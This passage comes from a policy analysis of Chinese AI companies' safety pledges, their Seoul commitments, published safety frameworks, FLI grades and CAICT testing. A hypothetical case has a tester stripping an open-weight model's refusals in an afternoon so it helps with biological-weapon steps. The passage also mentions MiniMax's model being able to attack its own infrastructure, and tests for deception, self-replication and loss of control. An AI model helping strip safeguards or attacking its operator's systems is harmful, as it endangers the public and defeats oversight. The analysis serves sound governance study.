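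Some of the similarities are hard to explain as coincidence. Both groups of companies promise to describe their models' capabilities, limitations and suitable uses. Both also promise to build AI that helps with major problems facing the world or society. The second promise is odd for a safety document, so two sets of drafters are unlikely to have thought of it separately.

But almost all of the overlap is with Seoul's list of best practices, which already drew on American companies' earlier commitments and the G7's Hiroshima Code. The AIIA could have borrowed from one of those instead. Seoul added a procedure of setting thresholds, publishing them and stopping if necessary, and little of that is in the pledge. There is therefore good evidence that the drafters knew and used the international texts, but weaker evidence that they worked from Seoul in particular. The pledge's date, seven months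 after the Seoul summit, does favour Singer's view.

Singer also makes the texts sound slightly more alike than they are. The article says both promise red-teaming "to identify severe threats" and transparency towards governments and the public. The pledge sets no such aim for red-teaming, and it promises transparency to "all stakeholders" without mentioning governments.

### Why are the red lines missing?

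Singer suggests that Beijing may regard red lines as too restrictive, which "could" explain the difference. This is a sensible conjecture, but the article cites no official or company that gave it as the reason.

China allowed public discussion of AI red lines. According to Concordia AI's review, Premier Li Qiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2024 that human control over AI was a red line. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a model framework for developers with "red lines" for unacceptable risk. Zhang and colleagues quote one of them, on making it easier to acquire and spread harmful biological agents. Neither example refutes Singer, because a speech doesn't bind companies and the model framework binds only those that adopt it. The government could accept both and still not want seventeen of its leading companies to promise to stop.

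The pledge may also lack red lines because its signatories were so varied. A mobile phone operator, a payments company and DeepSeek all had to accept the same text. Safety teams, encryption and penetration tests make sense for all three, but a threshold for biological weapons would be relevant to perhaps one. The companies may also have resisted. Only Zhipu had agreed to sign at the Seoul summit, so anyone who wanted the others to sign had a reason to leave out the most demanding promise. This is also guesswork, because the published texts don't show whether the ministry, the AIIA or the companies kept the red lines out, or whether anyone proposed them.

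### One dangerous model under both texts

An invented case shows what the differences mean in practice. A Beijing start-up has signed both texts, as Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI have. A week before it plans to put a new language model's weights on Hugging Face, its red team reports that the model can help people with no training in biology complete several steps towards a biological weapon that they could not manage with a search engine. The model normally refuses such requests, but one tester removed the refusals in an afternoon.

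Under the Seoul commitments, the company could first argue that the promises don't cover its model because it isn't frontier AI. Suppose the company doesn't argue this, or the model really is among the best.

The company then compares the results with the thresholds in its safety framework, as paragraph II requires. If it has set a threshold for biological weapons and the model exceeds it, paragraph IV applies. The company cannot reasonably count the refusals as protection once the weights are public. It could retrain the model without the dangerous material, or keep the weights private and offer the model only through its own service, with filters and monitoring. Either is allowed if the company concludes that the remaining risk is below the threshold. If nothing reduces the risk enough, the company has promised not to deploy the model and to stop developing it.

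A company that withholds a model's weights must also protect them from theft, because a stolen copy would be as dangerous as a released one. That makes the promise in paragraph III to secure unreleased weights important.

If the framework contains no threshold for biological weapons, paragraph IV does not apply to them, but the company would struggle to claim that it had set thresholds for severe risks. Under paragraph II, thresholds "should" also align with international agreements that the home government has joined, and China is a party to the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention has no test for language models, but it makes biological weapons a strange omission. If the company has published no framework, it has already broken its promise, whatever the model can do.

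The company also owes the public some account of how it applied its framework. Under paragraph VII, it can leave out details that would help someone build a weapon, but it should share them with trusted actors, including the Chinese government, "as appropriate". It has no clear duty to warn other developers or foreign governments.

The domestic pledge applies to the model whether or not it is at the frontier. The company has kept Commitment II by red-teaming the model before release. But a team that tested only classroom and hospital uses could also have kept it, and would have missed the problem.

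Under Commitment I, the company should have a risk baseline and a process for handling the risks it finds, but that process could end with a manager approving the release. The clause on open source gives the best argument for withholding the weights. Refusals that a tester can remove in an afternoon are not an "appropriate" measure against risk, and if no adequate measure exists, the only appropriate one may be to withhold the weights. That seems a fair reading, but the company could reply that the clause is about how to open-source a model safely and assumes the company will release it.

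In Commitment V, the company promised to inform the public of potential risks, so if it goes ahead, its documentation should include a warning that the model can help with a biological weapon. Malicious users would then learn from the warning which model to download. Commitment VI, read literally, could make matters worse, because the company also promised to share its safety research openly, and the pledge has no exception for dangerous information. Presumably nobody intended this, and a company could keep the warning general and the test details private without much fear of criticism.

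The emergency procedures in Commitment IV cover incidents in the company's infrastructure, so they would not help if someone downloaded the model after its release and ran it on a private computer. The pledge also does not require the company to report its finding to any authority, though Chinese law might.

Suppose the company releases the weights and says nothing about the test. An outside laboratory can download the model, remove the refusals and repeat the experiment. With a published Seoul framework, it can compare its results with the company's own threshold. If the model exceeds that threshold, the laboratory has evidence that the company either tested badly or broke its promise. Under the domestic pledge, the company never had to publish its baseline, so the laboratory could prove that the model is dangerous and still be unable to prove that the company broke its promise. The clearest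 breach would be the missing warning in the documentation.

Neither text has a rule for a company's most likely excuse for releasing a dangerous model, which is that a rival has already released one just as dangerous. Under the Seoul commitments, the company could write this exception into its thresholds in advance, since it may define them using any "relevant risk factors", but only in a public document. Under the domestic pledge, it could count the rival's model as part of what makes a baseline "realistic" without telling anyone.

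## Did the Chinese signatories publish the safety frameworks they promised at Seoul?

The latest evidence on each company indicates that none had published the framework it promised. Zhipu acknowledged in a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) that it had no published framework in June 2026, nearly sixteen months after the deadline. In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed the companies that had published frameworks, and MiniMax and 01.AI were not among them, though either could have published one since.

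Five signatories from other countries had also not published a safety framework by December 2025, and several companies that did publish one have since weakened their promises.

### Twelve out of twenty

METR introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023 and compares the ones that companies publish. In December 2025 it counted twelve, from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

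All twelve companies are on the Seoul list, where Google signed for its subsidiary Google DeepMind. Twenty companies had signed by then. None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, compared with twelve of the other seventeen. The five others without one were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics and the Technology Innovation Institute.

| Headquarters | Signatories | Published by December 2025 | Had not published |
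|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 9 | IBM, Inflection AI |
| Canada, France, South Korea, United Arab Emirates | 6 | 3 | Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute |
| China | 3 | 0 | Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI |

METR names only the companies that published, so this list of eight would be wrong if METR had missed a framework, such as one available only in Chinese. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) checked Zhipu and Mistral separately in 2026 and found that neither had published one. For the other six, METR's count is the only source.

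Three companies are too few to support much of a conclusion about China. If the eight signatories that had not published had been picked at random from all twenty, they would have included all three Chinese companies only about 5% of the time. But much of the gap is between American companies and everyone else. Six of the nine signatories from outside the United States had not published, and six picked at random from those nine would have included all three Chinese companies about 24% of the time.

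MiniMax and 01.AI signed three days before the Paris summit. That excuses them for missing the deadline, but not for publishing no framework in the following ten months. Nvidia and Magic joined the same day, and both had published frameworks by December.

Not all of the twelve were on time either. In July 2025, five months after the deadline, the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) still described xAI's framework as a draft.

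### Zhipu's changing answer

In a November 2025 evidence sheet, FLI, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, listed Zhipu's safety framework as published. Its July 2026 index says that the company has "no published framework". The two conflict because Zhipu's own survey answers changed.

In June 2025 Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute (FLI) that its safety framework was "Published & Implementation in progress". FLI evidently did not accept this, because a month later it advised Zhipu to publish the framework promised at Seoul.

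Zhipu gave the same answer that autumn. The Future of Life Institute copied it into the November evidence sheet without giving a source. The full report, the winter edition of the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), came out in December. It attributed the claim to Zhipu's survey response and added, "However, no public framework is found online."

In FLI's 2026 survey, sent out on 20 April, Zhipu instead chose the answer "No official Safety Framework published (yet)". In the same report's entry on the Seoul commitments, FLI also lists Zhipu as having signed but not published a framework.

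Zhipu most likely never published a framework. It could have published one in 2025 and withdrawn it by 2026, but FLI found none in either of its 2025 editions, and METR did not list one in December 2025.

It is less clear why Zhipu claimed otherwise. The survey had four possible answers: nothing published yet, or a published framework whose implementation was in progress, substantially complete or complete. A company already applying a private framework would have had to choose "nothing published", which would make it look as if it had done no work. Whoever filled in the form may have chosen the answer that best described the work and overlooked the word "published". The answer could also have been a mistake or an attempt to make the company look better.

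Another of Zhipu's answers supports the idea of a private framework. In all three surveys, the company said it had a written policy of notifying a regulator if a model exceeded its "unacceptable-risk" threshold, which the survey defines as the level that bars deployment under the company's own safety framework. Zhipu can't follow such a policy unless it has set a threshold. OpenAI, which has published its framework, said each time that it had no such written policy.

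Other answers show that survey responses are weak evidence. FLI asked the companies whether they had a plan for keeping artificial general intelligence (AGI) controllable and safe. Zhipu said in June 2025 that it had an internal plan, in autumn 2025 that it was still working on one, and in 2026 that it had an internal plan. It declined to describe its safety teams in June 2025, then reported three teams with 20 to 30 technical staff in the autumn and a "Safety Center" with more than ten in 2026. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean Zhipu cut staff, because the earlier one included a team that works on the later stages of training.

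Zhipu does not appear to have explained publicly why it has not published a framework. The closest it has come was telling FLI in 2026 that it was keeping its AGI plan private because the field is developing rapidly and many uncertainties remain. That would be a weak reason for not publishing the framework, because the Seoul text lets companies change their approach later. Zhipu could have published a first version and revised it.

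Reluctance to discuss extreme risks also doesn't explain why Zhipu hasn't produced the safety framework that would let outsiders check what it does. The company seems fairly willing to talk about safety. In October 2025 its chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. No other chief executive among the nine companies in FLI's 2026 index signed it. Zhipu has also answered all three surveys since mid-2025, while DeepSeek and Alibaba have answered none.

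### What FLI's grades measure

FLI has graded AI companies four times since December 2024. Its staff collect public documents and companies' survey answers and pass them to a panel of outside experts. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has sat on all four panels, and Yi Zeng, who works in Beijing, has sat on the last two. The experts give each company a grade from A+ to F in six areas. FLI converts the grades to numbers, with 4.3 for an A+ and zero for an F, and averages them.

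The first edition was the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024). The table shows the overall scores of the Chinese companies since then. Anthropic had the highest score each time.

| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Experts | Zhipu | DeepSeek | Alibaba | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 | 42 | 7 | 1.11 | not graded | not graded | 2.13 |
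| July 2025 | 7 | 33 | 6 | 0.62 | 0.37 | not graded | 2.64 |
| December 2025 | 8 | 35 | 8 | 1.12 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 2.67 |
| July 2026 | 9 | 37 | 7 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 2.66 |

In 2026 these scores meant a D- for Zhipu and Alibaba and an F for DeepSeek. FLI has not graded MiniMax or 01.AI.

The scores have always been low, but changes in them are hard to interpret. Zhipu and DeepSeek each gained at least half a point between July and December 2025, although neither published a framework in that time. A change in method may explain part of the rise. In July, FLI acknowledged that its approach was "rather Western-centric" and might lower Chinese companies' scores, since it rewards self-governance and public disclosure. In December, FLI included a summary of the relevant Chinese rules with the evidence it gave the experts, who praised several practices that those rules require. The panel and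 the indicators also changed between editions.

FLI also acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information, cannot verify what companies report about themselves, and lets the experts decide how much weight each indicator gets. Relying on public information makes it hard to distinguish companies that do little safety work from those that disclose little about it. FLI is also an advocacy group. Its chair, Max Tegmark, responded to the 2026 results by saying that AI companies are "sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The grades still have some value, but the gap between Zhipu's 0.88 and Alibaba's 0.87 is too small to be meaningful.

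The overall score is a poor guide to whether a company kept its Seoul promises. Of the 37 indicators in 2026, one deals directly with the Seoul commitments and four with the content of safety frameworks. Most of the others cover topics such as whistleblowing, user privacy and military contracts. As a result, Zhipu, which published no framework, scored higher (0.88) than xAI, which published one (0.65). Alibaba, which never signed at Seoul, scored about the same as Zhipu.

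The separate grade for safety frameworks is more relevant. In December 2024, two months before the deadline, Zhipu, Meta and xAI all had an F. By July 2025, Meta and xAI had frameworks, though xAI's was a draft, and their grades had risen to D+, while Zhipu still had an F.

The Future of Life Institute has graded Zhipu D- for safety frameworks since December 2025. It says that in 2026 companies without a framework could gain marks only for signing relevant commitments, though Zhipu and Alibaba got a little extra for having dedicated safety teams. One reviewer dismissed the signed commitments as "generic and used only as a reference". Signing the Seoul commitments alone seems to have added very little to a company's grade, since Mistral, which also signed and has no framework, got an F.

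### How much is in the published frameworks?

The promise to publish a framework is easy to keep, because the Seoul text doesn't name anyone to judge the framework's quality. Even a short, vague document would have put Zhipu on METR's list.

METR checked the twelve frameworks for the elements that matter most for the Seoul commitments. Nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development. Only six have all three: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

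By December 2025, only six of the twenty signatories had published a framework with both a capability threshold and a clear rule for stopping on each side. The other six that published frameworks may not have broken their promises. The Seoul text lets companies define thresholds by something other than capabilities, and a company might argue that a general promise to manage risk satisfies the promise to stop, though that is a generous reading.

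The frameworks vary a great deal. Microsoft's has four risk levels for weapons of mass destruction. A model reaches the second-highest level if, for instance, it gives someone with a science education meaningful help in making and using a known weapon. Cohere's framework is mostly about malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. Most of these harms are far from the catastrophes that the Seoul text seems intended to prevent. METR found no capability thresholds or conditions for halting a model in Cohere's framework, yet Cohere counts as one of the twelve.

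SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, analysed the published frameworks, and FLI used that analysis in the July 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index. No company got better than a C for its framework. In 2026 FLI's own reviewers gave Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D.

The reviewers' main complaint in 2026 was that the thresholds are rarely quantitative, so outsiders can't tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. The Seoul text calls for checkable thresholds, so this is a problem of compliance as well as quality. The reviewers also found that it was often unclear who could stop a release. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its safety advisory group, Meta's board has no power over deployment decisions, and xAI has not defined who decides.

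Zhipu is still worse off than a company with a mediocre framework. The reviewers could criticise Meta's thresholds and OpenAI's override because those companies had published them, but they had much less to assess in Zhipu's case.

### The retreat from promises to pause

In 2026 the leading Western companies also moved away from the most demanding part of the Seoul commitments. FLI's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a danger threshold. These are four of the six companies whose frameworks had all three elements in METR's comparison. FLI's index does not cover the other two, G42 and Microsoft.

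According to the reviewers:

- Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause unilaterally with a promise to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do;
- OpenAI left itself room to adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour;
- Google DeepMind in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework;
- Meta also backslid on its pause commitments.

One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". That worry seems fair, because Anthropic had the strongest framework by FLI's grades, and its rivals can now cite the retreat.

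The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach, so whether these changes break the commitments depends on how far that permission extends. If it covers only methods, which is the more natural reading, a company that will stop only when its rivals do has broken its commitment, because the text makes no exception for what competitors do.

The companies' argument for the change is that a developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that American companies should not pause unless the pause is global and includes China, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times (Ma, 2026). But every company can make the same argument about the others, and if they all act on it, nobody stops.

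The companies did better later in the year than their weaker promises to pause might suggest. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, reports that OpenAI said in November it had paused internal training of models to meet its safety standards. Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January to allow more time for work on safeguards.

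The Western leaders have loosened their published safety frameworks, so the gap between them and Zhipu is smaller than the publication count suggests, but it remains. FLI's reviewers noticed the changes by comparing old and new versions of public documents. Outsiders wouldn't know if Zhipu had loosened its internal thresholds just as much.

### Chinese companies' steps in late 2026

Since FLI stopped collecting evidence for its latest edition on 3 June 2026, several Chinese companies have become more careful about releasing their strongest models. However, none of the steps below amounts to a Chinese signatory publishing the safety framework it promised at Seoul.

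In August Zhipu delayed releasing the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, citing safety. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a news item on the website ChinaTechNews, reports that a researcher at Concordia AI believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. Zhipu also said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks.

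The Seoul commitments are supposed to produce decisions like delaying a risky release. But without a published framework, outsiders can't tell which threshold GLM-5.3 had reached, if any, what had to change before Zhipu would release the weights, or whether Zhipu would do the same next time. The delay is good evidence that Zhipu takes some account of these risks. It also makes it harder to understand why the company hasn't published a framework, since it must have had some grounds for its decision that it could write down.

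MiniMax took a similar step in December with its M4 model. The company said the model could break some modern encryption schemes and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. Ma reports that MiniMax restricted some capabilities in the public version and planned to offer them separately to a small number of Chinese research institutions. In the same article, Ma describes a risk policy from DeepSeek but mentions none from MiniMax. Ma was collecting examples of Chinese caution and would probably have included one, so the omission is a weak sign that MiniMax still had no such policy.

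DeepSeek did not sign the Seoul commitments, but it has published the document that looks most like a Seoul framework. On 3 December 2026 it posted a summary of its systemic risk policy on its website. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that the policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

In each of these four areas, DeepSeek places a new model in one of three tiers by comparing it with models that already exist. Liu describes how they work:

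- A model in the lowest tier, L1, is less capable in that area than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may release its weights once it passes the usual safety tests.
- A model in L2 matches or exceeds the strongest open-weight model but is below the best models that companies keep on their own servers. It needs further risk analysis, strict safeguards and the approval of an internal ethics committee.
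- A model in L3 matches or exceeds those best models. DeepSeek may release its weights only if tests show that the remaining risk is well below its red lines.

DeepSeek says it will not release a model if the risk is unacceptable. Before it open-sources any model, it also tests the model without the filters that protect its online service. The Seoul text leaves this precaution to each company's judgement. The ethics committee has at least seven members, from teams including management, security and legal, and can invite outside experts.

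The policy also has weaknesses. Its tiers are relative, so whenever another company releases a stronger open-weight model, more capable models qualify for L1, the lightest tier. If a rival releases a model that can help make a biological weapon, a slightly weaker one from DeepSeek falls into L1. There is a reasonable case for this, because the second model adds less danger than the first, but it lets careless companies set the standard for everyone else. As Liu reports it, the rule on unacceptable risk covers releasing a model but not developing one, so it is narrower than the Seoul promise.

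DeepSeek published a document of this kind, so Chinese law evidently doesn't prevent a leading AI company from doing so. This also weakens one possible excuse for the three signatories.

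## What has been done to carry out the domestic pledge?

Unlike the Seoul commitments, the domestic pledge has an organiser that follows it up. CAICT, which drafted the pledge, began collecting information on companies' practices in March 2025, and by July eighteen companies had reported theirs. However, the published results are short and general, and in January 2026 CAICT still described checking them as a future task.

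### The July 2025 framework

CAICT and several other institutions launched the 2025 framework on 26 July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Yu Xiaohui, president of CAICT and secretary-general of the AIIA, led the launch, joined by representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CCID, another government research institute. CAICT's announcement, reproduced in full in Secrss' *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025), lists no company among the presenters.

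The first five commitments hardly changed. In Commitment VI, companies now promise to assess how people might abuse AI systems "in frontier fields" and to prevent such abuse "in high-risk scenarios". But the framework does not define these fields or scenarios, so a company could claim to be keeping the promise whether it focuses on biological weapons or fake product reviews. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter issue about the conference, also notes the missing definitions.

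At the same session, Yu warned that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These would have been better examples for Commitment VI, and naming them would have made it much easier to check.

The new Commitment VI also drops the December 2024 version's promise of research on agents and embodied intelligence, including their "uncontrollable elements". The announcement gives no reason for the cut. The drafters may have considered loss of control a remote risk. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank, unnamed in the summary, ranked loss of control over artificial general intelligence as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. But the drafters may simply have wanted a more general text.

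Thirteen Chinese companies signed separate commitments on agent safety in early February 2026, again under the AIIA, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Soon after, OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model carry out tasks on a user's computer, became a national security worry in China. The AIIA responded by testing the cloud services that host OpenClaw and collecting good practices from their operators.

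Commitment VII is entirely new. In it, companies promise to take part in global discussions of AI safety and to share what they have learned about identifying, assessing and reducing risks. They also promise public education and skills training, to help close the gap between people and countries that benefit from AI and those that do not. The Seoul commitments include a looser promise to work towards sharing information, but none on training.

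### Who signed what?

Accounts conflict over who signed the 2025 framework. Karson Elmgren, Scott Singer and Oliver Guest wrote in AI Frontiers in October 2025 that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments". A reader commented on the article that this was "highly misleading", because the second round was only the AIIA's plan for future work, which companies had not signed yet. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2026 that five companies that had not signed the first text signed the updated one.

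The five companies are the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, and the cybersecurity companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. Concordia AI found them listed with the original seventeen on a website that CAICT and the AIIA launched in July 2025.

It is less clear which text they signed. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2025), a report on AI safety governance published in January 2026, says that 22 companies had signed the December 2024 pledge, which matches the original seventeen plus these five. The report then describes the 2025 framework without mentioning any signatories. The framework's preamble says that members of CnAISDA, a network of institutions, launched it.

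So the five most likely joined the original pledge, and it is unclear whether any company signed the 2025 framework separately. CAICT's count also suggests that DeepSeek had not withdrawn, since the total would otherwise be 21. Elmgren and colleagues do not say which list they used. It may have covered companies at the launch or companies that had made disclosures, and DeepSeek could have been missing from either list without having refused to sign anything.

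The reader was therefore probably right about the signatures, but "work plan" describes the text poorly, because the framework is a list of promises that "we" accept as a code of conduct. CAICT also said it would put the framework into practice with "the signatory companies" (签署企业), so it seems to regard the companies that signed the first version as covered by the second, though the companies may not agree.

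If the companies signed only the December 2024 text, none has clearly promised to guard against misuse in high-risk scenarios or to join international exchanges. Their older promise to study agents and "uncontrollable elements" would still stand, although the newer text omits it.

The five new signatories do little to extend the pledge to the most dangerous models, because none of them is mainly a developer of large language models. Moonshot, which is mainly such a developer, had still not signed. The commitments on user data and reliability are relevant to Vivo and Honor, though, because both put AI assistants on a great many phones.

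### What the companies disclosed

The joint website has 43 short descriptions of what companies do to keep the six commitments in the original pledge. CAICT reports that the descriptions cover topics including safety team structure, risk management plans, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency procedures.

The descriptions contain little detail. Concordia AI called them brief summaries of common practices, found them "relatively generic", and learned little from them about individual companies. Separate answers from 18 companies on six commitments would have produced 108 entries, but there are only 43 pooled summaries. A reader may learn from these that signatories set risk baselines, but not whether DeepSeek has one or at what level Tencent would hold back a model.

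CAICT's report does not name the eighteen companies. The reader who criticised the AI Frontiers article wrote that DeepSeek was one of them and linked to the website as evidence. If only signatories took part, at least thirteen of the eighteen were original signatories, because only five companies had joined since December, and up to four of the original seventeen had disclosed nothing by July.

Eighteen of the 22 companies responded, which is a good rate for a voluntary exercise. It is much better than the rate for the Future of Life Institute's surveys, which Zhipu answered but DeepSeek and Alibaba did not. The companies had good reason to cooperate with CAICT, which helps write the standards for their products. They also risked less by answering, because nobody would grade them and their answers would appear in a summary.

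Nobody outside the companies seems to have checked the answers. In its January 2026 report, CAICT suggests that the industry could "in future" use practical tests, trials in controlled settings and cooperation with third parties to make sure that disclosures are true and the measures work, so these checks had probably not yet taken place.

Even a check by CAICT would not be fully independent, because CAICT drafted the pledge and has an interest in its success. In its report, CAICT also thanks four signatories, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and China Mobile, for their guidance and help. Such ties are normal for an industry body, but they mean a favourable verdict from CAICT would need some corroboration.

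The report announces no second round of joint disclosures for 2026. New information that year came mainly from individual companies. Zhipu and MiniMax, for instance, had to publish detailed documents when they offered shares to the public. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* calls these documents a "new channel of visibility" into how the two companies present their safety work. Claims in them deserve more trust than unchecked entries on a website, because a company that misleads investors takes a legal risk. But the documents are meant to sell shares, so companies have little reason to dwell on tests that their models failed.

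DeepSeek's risk policy of December 2026 has far more detail than the joint website, but it came almost two years after DeepSeek signed the pledge.

### CAICT's testing

The other method CAICT announced in July 2025 was "testing and verification". CAICT already had a set of safety tests for AI models, which it had launched in 2024 with more than 30 other organisations through the AIIA. The set has since grown to over a million test items, and testers use more than twenty attack methods to get models to misbehave.

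Companies choose whether to take part in CAICT's safety evaluations. For the 2026 round, they register their models, CAICT tests them in June and July, and it then issues certificates and publicises the results. This account comes from *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), an issue of the ChinAI newsletter by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. Ding found some of CAICT's earlier tests "very intriguing" but noted that most of the reported results are anonymised. For example, the assessments CAICT released in July 2025 covered fifteen models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, and showed how many fell into each risk category but mostly not which ones.

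Anonymity probably makes companies more willing to submit their models, and a company can still use a bad result to fix the problem. But anonymity also prevents the public from using the results to hold individual companies to their promises.

CAICT's tests also don't cover most of the pledge, because they measure how models behave rather than what companies do. A model could do well even if its developer had never appointed a safety leader or encrypted its customers' files. A bad result would at least be a reason to ask what the company's own red team had found.

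On 10 February 2026 CAICT published version 2.0 of its tests, which adds deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. This version would match the new line on misuse in Commitment VI much better. But Concordia AI found that the tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new list, and could not tell when CAICT would test the rest. In 2025 CAICT's published results had narrowed to made-up answers and the security of coding models.

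CAICT is also leading work on an industry standard for managing AI risks, with specific requirements for a company's organisation, processes and controls, the subjects of Commitment I. CAICT does not present the standard as part of the pledge, but the AIIA's earlier recommendations on algorithms later contributed to binding rules, and the standard could similarly lead to binding requirements. For instance, a customer could require its suppliers to meet the standard, and a statement on a supplier's website would then not be enough.

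Another CAICT project is a database of AI vulnerabilities, with a procedure for security companies and independent researchers to report what they find. The database could receive the vulnerability reports described in Commitment IV, which does not specify a recipient.

### The Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework

The most detailed Chinese safety framework of 2025 came from a state-backed research institute, not from a company that signed the pledge. The Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI and published it in July 2025, around the time of the World AI Conference.

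The framework uses two kinds of threshold. A yellow line is an early warning that a model is becoming dangerous in some area, and a red line marks a risk that is unacceptable. Together they divide models into three groups:

- A model below the yellow line needs only the usual precautions.
- As a model approaches or passes the yellow line, the developer adds protections and oversight before going any further.
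- If a model crosses the red line, the developer may have to restrict its release or stop developing it.

The lines cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, AI research that runs without human control, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. This list is much more specific than "high-risk scenarios".

Before training a model, the developer predicts its abilities from scaling laws, which describe how models tend to improve with more data and computing power. It tests the model before release and keeps monitoring it afterwards. For biological risks, Zhang and colleagues report that the framework prescribes two existing sets of test questions, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench. The red line concerns whether the model makes harmful agents easier to acquire and spread. A high score is a useful warning but only indirect evidence of this,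 because a model might know the answers and still be of little practical help to a beginner.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI also applied the framework to eighteen leading models to check whether any had crossed its thresholds. At least one Chinese institution has therefore shown that developers can turn broad worries about catastrophe into tests that produce results. The laboratory also helped launch the 2025 framework, but Commitment I still calls for "realistic" baselines from companies without giving an example.

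No signatory appears to have adopted the Shanghai framework. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a model for developers to follow but name none that did. CAICT advises developers to decide how much frontier risk they will accept, gives OpenAI's framework as its example, and does not mention the Shanghai one. A company could be using the Shanghai framework internally without saying so, but a company that made the effort to adopt it would probably want public credit.

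DeepSeek's policy does not seem to adopt the Shanghai lines either. Its tiers depend on how a model compares with other companies' models, whereas the Shanghai lines depend on what the model can do. DeepSeek's four risk areas are also closer to the four in the EU's Code of Practice, as Zhang and colleagues summarise it. DeepSeek may have had European customers and regulators in mind, though the overlap alone doesn't prove it.

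### The evidence on each commitment

There is reasonable evidence that several large signatories have the safety teams and risk management structures that Commitment I requires. CAICT reports that Tencent and Alibaba have set up bodies to govern AI safety and that China Mobile has issued internal guidelines on AI risks. Zhipu has described safety teams in survey answers, and Concordia AI reported in October 2026 that ByteDance had a new safety department. However, a company can have a safety team without giving it much power. CAICT also complains that AI safety in large companies usually belongs to one business unit, which struggles to coordinate the engineers, lawyers and IT staff elsewhere in the company.

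A company would break Commitment I if it had no safety leader, no risk baseline, or no process for handling the risks it found. Only an insider could verify most of this. The clause on open-source releases is easier for outsiders to judge, since anyone can examine a published model. Zhipu's delay in releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's tests without its online filters are good examples of compliance with this clause. Releasing the weights of a powerful model with no safety measures would be a clear breach.

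**Commitment II, on red-teaming.** In 2025 the companies disclosed some of their red-teaming methods, but not which company used which method. Zhang and colleagues write that DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can replicate themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but has not published the results. Such testing would go well beyond the classroom and hospital uses that the pledge lists as priorities.

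A company would breach Commitment II by releasing or updating a model that a specialist team had not tested. This is most likely to happen with small updates, because companies make them often and rarely describe the testing. The companies did not promise that their models would pass the tests, so an unsafe model does not by itself prove a breach. The think tank mentioned in Concordia AI's newsletter found that most of the coding models it tested had inadequate safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. The developers could all have red-teamed those models, seen the same weakness and released them anyway without clearly breaking the commitment.

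There is little evidence that companies have carried out **Commitment III**, on data. Ant Group worked with researchers from Tsinghua University and Nanyang Technological University on a method for detecting polluted material in a model's vocabulary, which should help with cleaning training data. But this research does not show that Ant Group or any other company encrypts customers' files.

A company would break the promise if it stored business data unencrypted, let staff read private files without authorisation, or ignored signs of data poisoning. A leak would be a reason to investigate, but whether it broke the promise would depend on its cause. For example, CAICT describes a weakness in Ollama, a program for running models such as DeepSeek's on one's own computers. Its default settings let outsiders access the service without a password, so users could have lost data. However, DeepSeek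 did not run those computers, and its promise sensibly covers only data it handles itself.

The most concrete examples in CAICT's report concern **Commitment IV, on infrastructure**. Tencent has built a tool that checks about thirty kinds of AI software component for known vulnerabilities. iFlytek audits the code of its training platform, the interfaces customers use to access its models, and its administration pages, and then attacks them to look for weak points. MiniMax said that its M4 model could attack the company's own infrastructure, which suggests that the company had tested this.

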